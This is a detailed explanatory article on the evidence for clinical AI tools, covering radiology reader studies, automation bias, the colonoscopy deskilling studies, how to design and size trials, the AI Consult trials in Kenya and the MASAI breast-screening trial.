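In studies of medical images, several radiologists usually read the same set of scans with and without AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues found 34 such studies and pooled 23. With AI, average sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. Radiologists found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which they could not have done just by changing how readily they called a scan suspicious.

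These gains may not carry over to a clinic. On average, 49% of the patients in the image sets had cancer. Based on the pooled figures for AI-assisted reading, about 86% of positive readings would be correct in such a set, but only 6% would be correct in a group where 1% have cancer.

Radiologists may also read scans differently when they expect half of them to show cancer. Sánchez reports that specificity in MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, was 98.5% both with and without AI. The images and cancers in MASAI differ from those in most of the laboratory studies, but the pooled specificity implies recalling 13% of healthy people, and a screening programme could not function at that rate.

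A laboratory reading doesn't affect a patient's care, and the radiologist usually answers one question instead of writing a full report. The studies were also small, with a median of about six readers and 160 images. In four of them, readers gave an answer, saw the AI's output straight away and could then change their answer, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the scan twice. To isolate the AI's effect, researchers would need a comparison group who took a second look without it. Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies.

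### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's advice even when it is wrong. A doctor may accept a false finding, or overlook a real one because the tool didn't mark it. Sánchez cites experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI made either kind of mistake, and a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors who had training in AI. Such studies are mostly small or simulated, so they show that automation bias exists but not how much harm it does in practice.

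In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, suggests that doctors may see agreeing with an AI tool they doubt as less risky than having to defend a decision to overrule it.

Automation bias can limit the benefit of an accurate tool. Suppose a doctor reads 1,000 scans and gets 80% of them right, while a tool gets 90% right.

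| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone right | 740 | 60 |
| Doctor alone wrong | 160 | 40 |

The tool could correct the doctor on 160 scans and mislead the doctor on 60. If the doctor accepts the tool's answer in half of all disagreements, the tool corrects 80 errors and causes 30, so the doctor gets 850 scans right, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the tool alone. A doctor who could always tell which of them was right would get 960 right. A doctor who accepted only a quarter of the good advice but three-quarters of the bad would correct 40 errors and add 45, which is worse than having no tool.

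Readers cannot see these two effects in a study that reports only the overall score. Researchers can measure them by recording each doctor's answer before and after the advice and counting the changes in each direction. The test cases should include the tool's mistakes, at about the rate they occur in practice. If a study contains only cases the tool gets right, automation bias will look like an improvement.

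### Loss of skill

Using a tool for a long time might also make doctors worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious areas on the screen. Whether using the software prevents cancer is a separate question that needs randomised trials.

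*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the software was introduced, the date of the procedure determined whether it was on or off. The researchers compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma.

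| Period | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after the software was introduced. Doctors then seemed to do better with the software than without it, but no better than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of AI in colonoscopy may have overstated its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison groups had become used to having it.

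The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

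Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but this could not remove the effect of a heavier workload. A comparison group of centres that took on the extra patients without introducing AI would have helped to separate the effect of AI from that of the workload.

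The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). This is only partly reassuring, because the confidence interval includes a fall of almost half.

A later study found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but 36.3% was not significantly higher than 31.9% after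 adjustment for differences between the doctors.

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that interval. The Norwegian study weakens the case for a large effect, but it also had no comparison group, and it used different software and a different measure of detection.

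*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, discusses a three-year study at one centre that also found no decline in doctors' performance when they did colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. Some of the study's researchers had helped develop the software. The editorial contrasts this result with the decline in the Polish study, which it says was worst among less experienced doctors. However, all 19 doctors in the Polish study were experienced.

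A drop in doctors' performance without AI need not be a loss overall. In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may practise one part of a task less and put more effort into others, such as making sure they see the whole bowel. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital does not preserve the skills it needs when the software fails. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. In their published reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors describe their study as generating a hypothesis rather than settling the question.

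The invented hospital should watch for a similar effect among the 8,740 patients its alert does not flag. If nurses came to rely on the alert and checked these patients less closely, ten more of them might deteriorate. With staff acting on half the alerts, the net number of deteriorations prevented would fall from 30 to 20, and the number of alerts per deterioration prevented would rise from 42 to 63. A review of how staff responded to alerts would miss these ten patients, because the tool never flagged them.

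## Designing a prospective study that can show benefit

Trying the invented alert on a few wards is too small a test to show whether patients benefit. Researchers usually need a randomised trial, which assigns the tool by chance so that any other differences between the groups are accidental. Trials are slow and expensive, and existing evidence sometimes makes one unnecessary.

### When accuracy is enough

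Lord, Irwig and Simes argued in 2006 that an accuracy study can be enough if a new test finds the same patients as an existing test and trials have already shown that treating those patients helps them. Suppose software that checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic damage picks out the same patients as eye specialists do. Laser treatment protects the sight of patients diagnosed by specialists, so it should work just as well when software makes the diagnosis. A hospital could therefore adopt the software for its speed or price based on an accuracy study alone. The argument fails if the software also flags patients whose damage is too slight for specialists to see. The treatment trials did not include such patients, so nobody knows whether treatment helps them.

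Reviewers call this combination of accuracy studies and separate treatment trials "linked evidence". GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, allows linked evidence, but reviewers lower their confidence when a link is indirect. The estimate that the invented alert prevents 60 deteriorations per 10,000 admissions has one very weak link, the assumed effect of treatment.

*Target practice* (Lord, Staub and colleagues, 2011) discusses how to choose a clinically relevant target condition for an accuracy study. For the alert, the relevant condition is only deterioration that earlier treatment would prevent. An accuracy study cannot measure that directly, so the hospital needs a trial.

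### Whom to randomise

The control group should get the care that the hospital already provides, including any paper early warning score.

The hospital's computer could randomise each admission, showing staff the alerts for half the patients and hiding them for the rest. This design needs the fewest patients, but the same nurses look after both groups. Nurses who learn from the alerts how deterioration starts may spot it sooner in the control patients, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. They may also keep control patients waiting while they respond to alerts about other patients, which would exaggerate the tool's benefit.

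A cluster-randomised trial avoids most of this mixing by randomising whole groups, such as wards or clinicians. It needs more patients than a trial that randomises individuals, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. It also needs many wards, because with only two in each arm, one excellent senior nurse could decide the result.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the alert, and wards switch to it at set intervals in random order until all of them have it. This suits a hospital that has already decided to introduce the tool but can train only a few wards at a time. Because more wards have the alert later in the trial, a mild winter or extra intensive-care beds near the end could look like a benefit of the alert, so the analysis has to allow for changes over time. *Multiple Clinical Trial Designs for AI* (2026), a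 tutorial for researchers, covers cluster and stepped-wedge designs, and its case studies include AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes.

A before-and-after study compares outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a tool. The Polish colonoscopy study described earlier shows the weakness of this design, because the doctors' workload rose at about the same time. Adding a comparison group helps separate the tool's effect from other changes like this. ISRCTN, a trial registry, lists a study of Patchs, an online system through which patients contact general practices in England. The researchers planned to compare how long urgent requests took at 20 practices with a new AI triage feature and 20 without it, both before and after the feature arrived.

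Suppose the deterioration rate falls from 4.0% to 3.4% on wards that get the alert and from 4.0% to 3.7% on wards that don't. The estimated effect is then 0.3 percentage points, instead of the 0.6 given by a before-and-after comparison of the alert wards alone. This estimate assumes that both groups of wards would have improved equally without the alert, which is doubtful if the wards with the keenest staff volunteered for it.

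### What to measure

Researchers choose one primary outcome in advance to decide a trial's main result. Deterioration has a serious flaw as a primary outcome because it includes transfers to intensive care, which doctors decide on. If alerts led doctors to transfer patients earlier, those transfers would count against the alerts even though they were better care.

Using death within 30 days of admission as the outcome would avoid this problem. A fixed period also counts deaths that the alert only postponed until after discharge. But deaths are rarer than deteriorations, so the trial would have to be much larger. Researchers often respond by combining several events into a composite outcome, which is hard to interpret if most of the events are minor.

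Staff have to see an alert to respond to it, so they know which study group they are in. Researchers can still hide group assignment from patients and from the people who assess outcomes. Hiding it matters a lot when assessors judge whether a diagnosis was correct, but little when they count deaths.

The trial should also count harms, including unnecessary tests, missed deteriorations among unflagged patients and delays to other patients' care while staff answer alerts. Even if none of n patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 3/n, so a trial with 3,000 patients in the alert group could miss a harm that affects one patient in 1,000.

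### How many patients

The usual formula for a yes-or-no outcome, with p₁ and p₂ as the event rates in the two groups, is:

- patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 assumes the conventional 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists and 80% chance of detecting one that does, which is called power. If the alert cuts deteriorations from 4.0% to 3.4%, the bracket is 0.0384 + 0.0328, or 0.0712. Dividing by 0.006² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 15,500 patients per group.

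| What the trial would have to detect | Event rates | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deteriorations, if staff answer every alert | 4.0% and 3.4% | 15,500 |
| The smallest benefit the hospital considers worthwhile | 4.0% and 3.58% | 32,400 |
| Fewer deteriorations, if staff answer half the alerts | 4.0% and 3.7% | 64,500 |
| Fewer deteriorations than with a paper score that prevents 40 | 3.6% and 3.4% | 132,500 |
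| 12 fewer deaths per 10,000, if 2% of patients die within 30 days | 2.0% and 1.88% | 207,000 |

When staff respond to only half of a tool's alerts, the benefit halves, and the trial needs four times as many patients to detect it. Fixing a poor response rate before the trial is therefore much cheaper than recruiting enough patients to compensate for it.

These figures are for a trial that randomises individual patients. For a cluster trial, researchers multiply them by the design effect:

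- design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per cluster, and the ICC (intraclass correlation coefficient) is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With 1,000 admissions per ward and an ICC of 0.001, the design effect is about 2, so each group needs 31,000 patients, or 31 wards, instead of 15,500 patients. Running the trial for longer would reduce the number of wards needed, but with this ICC it could not fall below 16 per group, which is more than most single hospitals could provide.

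The hospital could run a smaller trial by randomising only the patients whom the tool flags. The software would run silently on everyone and, each time a patient crossed the threshold, show or withhold the alert at random. Among flagged patients, the expected deterioration rates are 23.8% without the alert and 19.0% with it. Detecting that difference would take about 1,160 flagged patients per group, which would require 18,400 admissions in total instead of 31,000. But this trial could not show whether nurses neglected the patients whom the tool didn't flag, and the same nurses would again look after both groups.

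### Fixing the version and reporting the trial

A trial is easiest to interpret if the model stays the same throughout. Developers can change it during a run-in period, whose patients don't count towards the main result, and then freeze it. If a safety fix or a supplier's update is unavoidable, the researchers should record its date and check whether results differ between versions. By the time the results are published, a newer model may have replaced the one tested.

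Two checklists from 2020 set out what researchers should report about a trial of an AI tool, SPIRIT-AI for the trial's plan and CONSORT-AI for its final report. They extend general checklists for trials with items on AI, such as the version of the algorithm, how staff obtain and select the input data, what happens when data are missing or poor, how the output contributes to decisions and how the researchers analyse the tool's errors. Without these details, another hospital cannot tell whether it would be using the same tool in the same way, although following the checklists does not make a trial good.

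### AI Consult in 2025: fewer errors in the notes

Two studies of the same tool in Kenya show how much the choice of outcome matters. Penda Health runs primary care clinics, mostly in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training treat most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for critical ones. Officers must acknowledge a red alert, but they decide how to respond.

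Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda called this a quality-improvement study, but randomly gave half the officers in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had access, then read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They scored four aspects of care from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows the results after a one-month run-in. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and numbers needed to treat (NNTs).

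| Type of error | Rate without the tool | Relative reduction | NNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 35% | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 57% | 12.7% | 13.9 |

An NNT of 13.9 means that for about every 14 visits with AI Consult, one fewer had a treatment error in the opinion of a doctor reading the notes. This is a process outcome. The panel judged that more than half of the visits without the tool had a treatment error, but only 4.3% of the patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later said they were not feeling better. Most patients evidently recovered despite the errors, or the errors were less serious than they seemed in the notes.

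With AI Consult, 3.8% of patients were not feeling better, 0.5 percentage points fewer than without it. If that difference were real, the number needed to treat would be 200, but it was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had not answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading outcome. Patients given inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate drugs (12.3%), perhaps because they had received the medicine they wanted.

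The error ratings have weaknesses too. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was a treatment error was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The tool also encouraged officers to write longer notes, and a longer note can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, their notes were typically 600 characters long, compared with 490 for officers without the tool. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

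A study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this concern about notes is justified. Health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, then rated both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescribing for 54% of the 660 patients. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had seen the patients found little or no improvement.

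The model's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's decisions as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. These results may not apply to Penda, whose officers have different training and whose tool interrupts only for serious concerns. But they show that a reviewer who has only the notes can see an improvement where a doctor who has met the patient does not.

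### AI Consult in 2026: no clear effect on patients

Four days after the first study ended, a trial of AI Consult that measured patient outcomes began enrolling at Penda's clinics. PATH, the global health non-profit that sponsored the trial, had announced the plan in March in *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025). The Gates Foundation funded the trial.

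Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, a composite of returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level or emergency care, and safety events ranging from an inappropriate prescription to death. Callers who did not know each patient's group telephoned on days 3 and 14, and two family doctors independently judged each possible failure.

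| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalised or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not show a benefit.

As in the first study, the notes improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But the study found no detectable difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever, prescribed malaria drugs or diagnosed high blood pressure. The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases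 and partly in 57.3%.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult (odds ratio 1.08), but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. A likely reason is that the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows how such an imbalance can reverse a result.

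| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients it is used for attend the clinic where failures are common. Adjusting for clinic removes this distortion. Adjusting for officer also prevents a few officers with many failures from dominating the result.

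The adjusted estimate is therefore better, but it depends heavily on the statistical model. There were 196 failures among 103 officers, an average of fewer than two each, which gives the model little information for separating the effect of the tool from differences between officers and clinics. Randomising officers separately within each clinic, as Penda did in the first study, would probably have produced more similar groups that needed less adjustment.

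Other features of the trial could have shifted the result in either direction. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, a gap of 32 in a trial with fewer than 200 failures in total. The main analysis also excluded 306 patients who had seen officers from both groups. Some control officers may have used AI Consult in the earlier study, where officers with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before it flagged them. If they kept that skill, the trial would underestimate the benefit.

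### From failures per 1,000 to an NNT

The adjusted analysis estimated five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 13 fewer to 1 more. Five fewer per 1,000 is an NNT of 200, and the interval runs from one failure prevented for every 77 patients to one caused for every 1,000. In the notation described earlier, this is NNTB 200 (NNTH 1,000 to ∞ to NNTB 77).

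If both studies' estimates were right, officers would have to avoid about 14 treatment errors to prevent one treatment failure. This comparison is rough, because the studies covered different visits and used different judges, but it shows how misleading it would be to read the NNT of 13.9 as a benefit to patients.

An NNT of 200 could still be excellent value. The language model cost $0.04 per patient, or $8 per failure prevented, not counting the cost of building and supporting the tool. In the trial, spending on antibiotics was also $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

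### Planning for a halving

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. By the formula above, with their design effect of 1.5 and an allowance for losing 10% of patients, this requires about 7,700 patients, and they aimed for 9,000. The control group's failure rate was 2.0%, as they had assumed, although they write that failures were rarer than anticipated and that this limited the trial's precision. The problem was that they had planned for a much larger effect than the tool was likely to have.

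Halving treatment failures was never a very realistic target, although it would matter to patients. In the first study, AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. Even if such errors caused every treatment failure, failures would probably fall by about that much, not by 50%. PATH announced the trial before the first study had finished, so the planners could not have known these figures. But they knew that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, which should have suggested a smaller target.

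At $0.04 per patient, a benefit much smaller than a halving would still be worthwhile. The next table shows how many patients a trial would need to detect smaller benefits, using the same design effect but making no allowance for losses.

| Fall in treatment failures | Event rates | Patients in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as planned | 2.0% and 1.0% | 7,000 |
| 23%, close to the adjusted estimate | 2.0% and 1.55% | 40,000 |
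| 16%, matching the fall in diagnostic errors | 2.0% and 1.68% | 83,000 |

Hospitalisation or death would be a more convincing outcome, but a trial would need about 120,000 patients to detect a 25% reduction, even before allowing for clustering. Agweyu and colleagues report simulations suggesting that more than 100,000 patients would be needed to detect modest differences in such rare events, and they decided not to extend the trial.

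A trial restricted to visits with a red alert might need fewer patients. In the first study, the reduction in diagnostic errors was about twice as large in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis (31.5%) as in all visits. Penda's software could already record the alerts that officers without the tool would have seen. However, officers with AI Consult triggered fewer red alerts over time, so by the end of the study the red-alert visits in the two groups were no longer comparable. To keep the groups comparable, the software would have to randomise each alert as it arose, so the same officer would work both with and without the tool.

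### How the researchers and others read the result

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one remains possible. This is fair, though the evidence against a large benefit is not overwhelming. Halving the failure rate would mean 10 fewer failures per 1,000, which is inside the credible interval, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio only just excludes a halving. Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that Penda's high standards left little room for improvement and that 14 days may be too short to see some benefits.

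The claim that the tool was safe needs more caution. Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to AI Consult, but with 4,693 patients in the AI group, the trial could easily have missed a serious harm that affects one patient in 2,000. The paper acknowledges that it cannot establish equivalent safety. Two of its authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

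In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, senior author Bilal Mateen calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering". His co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many conditions in primary care get better without treatment, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. This is a reason to expect a small benefit, and it also explains why a benefit would be hard to detect.

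NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and the article does not mention that there were more failures with the tool than without it. Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor and data scientist who was not involved in the trial, praised it for going beyond simulated tests. But he expects AI to help most by giving more people timely access to care, which the trial did not measure.

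Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon who was also not involved in the trial, warned NPR that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continuing oversight. Three months before the trial was published, Okumu (2026) had cautioned in *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* against celebrating too early, because the two studies of AI Consult showed different results. The studies differ less than their headlines suggest. Both found better notes and estimated about five fewer bad outcomes per 1,000 patients, but chance could explain that difference in either study.

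## What randomised trials have found so far

In a trial in Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues found that AI Consult improved clinical notes, but they found no clear effect on treatment failures. Few other trials of medical AI measure what happens to patients. Most measure whether a tool helps clinicians find more abnormalities, work faster or make different decisions, and most report that it does.

### Counting the trials

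Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials*, found 65 trials of prediction tools published between 2010 and October 2020. The tool significantly improved the main outcome in 40 of them and showed no benefit in the other 25 (38%). Only 28 of the trials tested machine learning, and the other 37 tested conventional statistical models, although a commentary on the review by Marwaha and Kvedar (2022), *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact*, describes all 65 as trials of AI. The machine-learning tools succeeded more often than the conventional ones. But among the 17 trials with a low risk of bias, that advantage shrank for deep learning, which uses large neural networks, and disappeared for other kinds of machine learning.

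Later reviews found more trials and more successes. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, counted 86 trials up to November 2023, of which 70 (81%) had a favourable main result. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, a 2026 review, cites a separate count of 39 trials, 77% of which favoured the AI tool. The newest count, by Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, covers only heart and circulatory disease. It includes 31 trials up to April 2026, of which 22 (71%) reported a significant benefit.

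These success rates are suspiciously high. In the review by Han and colleagues, 65 of the 81 trials that set out to show an improvement did so (80%). Trials with the usual 80% power would succeed this often if every tool worked as well as its designers had hoped. It is more likely that some unsuccessful trials were never published, as Han and colleagues suspect, and that many researchers chose outcomes that were easy to change.

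The choice of outcomes supports the second explanation. In 46 of the 86 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic yield or performance, such as how many polyps a doctor found. In the other trials, it was how care was managed (18 trials), patients' behaviour or symptoms (15) or clinicians' decisions (7). In *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022) count finding polyps as a clinical outcome, so their figure of 34 trials out of 41 with clinical outcomes is less encouraging than it seems. Ong and colleagues used a stricter definition and found only three trials out of 31 whose main outcome was death, a new vascular event or the return of a disease.

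Many of the trials also have weaknesses that could have exaggerated the benefit. Ong and colleagues rated seven of the 31 as having a low risk of bias. Staff usually knew which patients had the AI tool. In the review by Han and colleagues, 63% of trials took place at a single centre. Plana and colleagues found that none of the 41 trials they examined reported every item on the CONSORT-AI checklist, and 38 did not analyse the tool's errors.

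AI tools also don't reliably save time. In the review by Han and colleagues, 52 trials measured how long the work took. AI significantly reduced that time in 18 of them and increased it in 13.

### Breast screening

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. MASAI, the screening trial mentioned earlier, tested whether software could reduce that work. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

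The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, so this outcome is closer to patient benefit than the number of cancers found at screening, but it is still a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer.

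The final results appeared in January 2026. In the table, the number of cancers radiologists found at screening is calculated from the published sensitivities and the counts of interval cancers.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
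| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found one more cancer for about every 700 women screened (95% confidence interval roughly 430 to 1,960). They did not recall more healthy women, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that they did 44% less reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval, an 18% increase, is just inside the trial's 20% margin, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. It may also prevent interval cancers, but the trial did not show that it does.

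News reports mostly presented the difference as a proven reduction. AusDoc's headline says that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%". Lund University also announced 12% fewer, and published the counts, 82 and 93, but not the confidence interval or the P value of 0.41. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* leaves out the word "interval" and says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, but the women screened with AI had more breast cancers diagnosed in total.

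The difference is also small in absolute terms. Calculated from the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, it is 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, or one fewer per 4,700. The confidence interval runs from one more interval cancer per 3,600 women to one fewer per 1,400, so it includes no difference. A trial would need about 570,000 women in each group, more than ten times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

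The same caution applies to the types of interval cancer. Lund University reports 27% fewer aggressive subtypes (43 cancers against 59), but the confidence interval for the ratio, about 0.49 to 1.08, includes 1, which would mean no difference. Gommers and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive.

**Overdiagnosis.** As the table shows, radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. The trial assigned women at random, so the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with. Most of the other 65 must therefore be cancers that would have appeared more than two years later or would never have caused any trouble. Finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble is called overdiagnosis, and it harms women because they have surgery, radiotherapy or drugs they didn't need.

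Sensitivity cannot distinguish between the two, because a harmless cancer found at screening counts as a success. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, which is most of the reported improvement.

Some details make such an extreme case unlikely. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones. In-situ cancers have not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they started, and they are a common source of overdiagnosis. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. These could be dangerous cancers caught early or slow ones that would have stayed small.

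The next screening round should help to settle this. If AI mainly leads to earlier diagnoses, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers in that round. If it finds harmless cancers, the gap of 65 will remain. Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, says in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that studies of later rounds are needed to understand the long-term benefits and risks.

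### Colonoscopy

Researchers have run more randomised trials of AI in endoscopy than in any other field. Gastroenterology accounts for 37 of the 86 trials in the review by Han and colleagues. All 37 tested software that analyses video while the doctor works, and in all but one the main outcome was a measure such as how many growths the doctor found or missed. Twenty-nine had favourable results. Wuhan University and three companies ran 24 of the 37, so the results are less independent than if 37 separate groups had run the trials. The software rarely saves time. Of the 32 trials that measured procedure time, 12 found that the procedure took longer with the software and two found that it was quicker.

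The software almost certainly helps doctors find more adenomas. A 2024 meta-analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 trials with about 36,000 patients. With the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. Doctors would need to use the software in about 13 colonoscopies to find an adenoma in one more person (NNT about 13, roughly 10 to 18).

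Most adenomas never become cancer, so this number is a weak measure of patient benefit. The case for the software rests partly on a large American study from 2014, in which each additional percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of later bowel cancer among that doctor's patients. But doctors who find more adenomas may also examine the bowel more carefully and remove growths more completely, and the software does neither. Most of the extra adenomas it finds are small. In the meta-analysis, the number of advanced growths found per colonoscopy was almost the same with the software (0.16) as without it (0.15).

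No trial has followed patients long enough to count cancers. Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) therefore used a simulation to estimate what the extra detection would achieve over ten years.

| Per 10,000 people screened | Modelled change | Number screened for one |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 11 fewer | 910 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 2 fewer | 5,000 |
| People having more frequent follow-up colonoscopies | 635 more | 16 |

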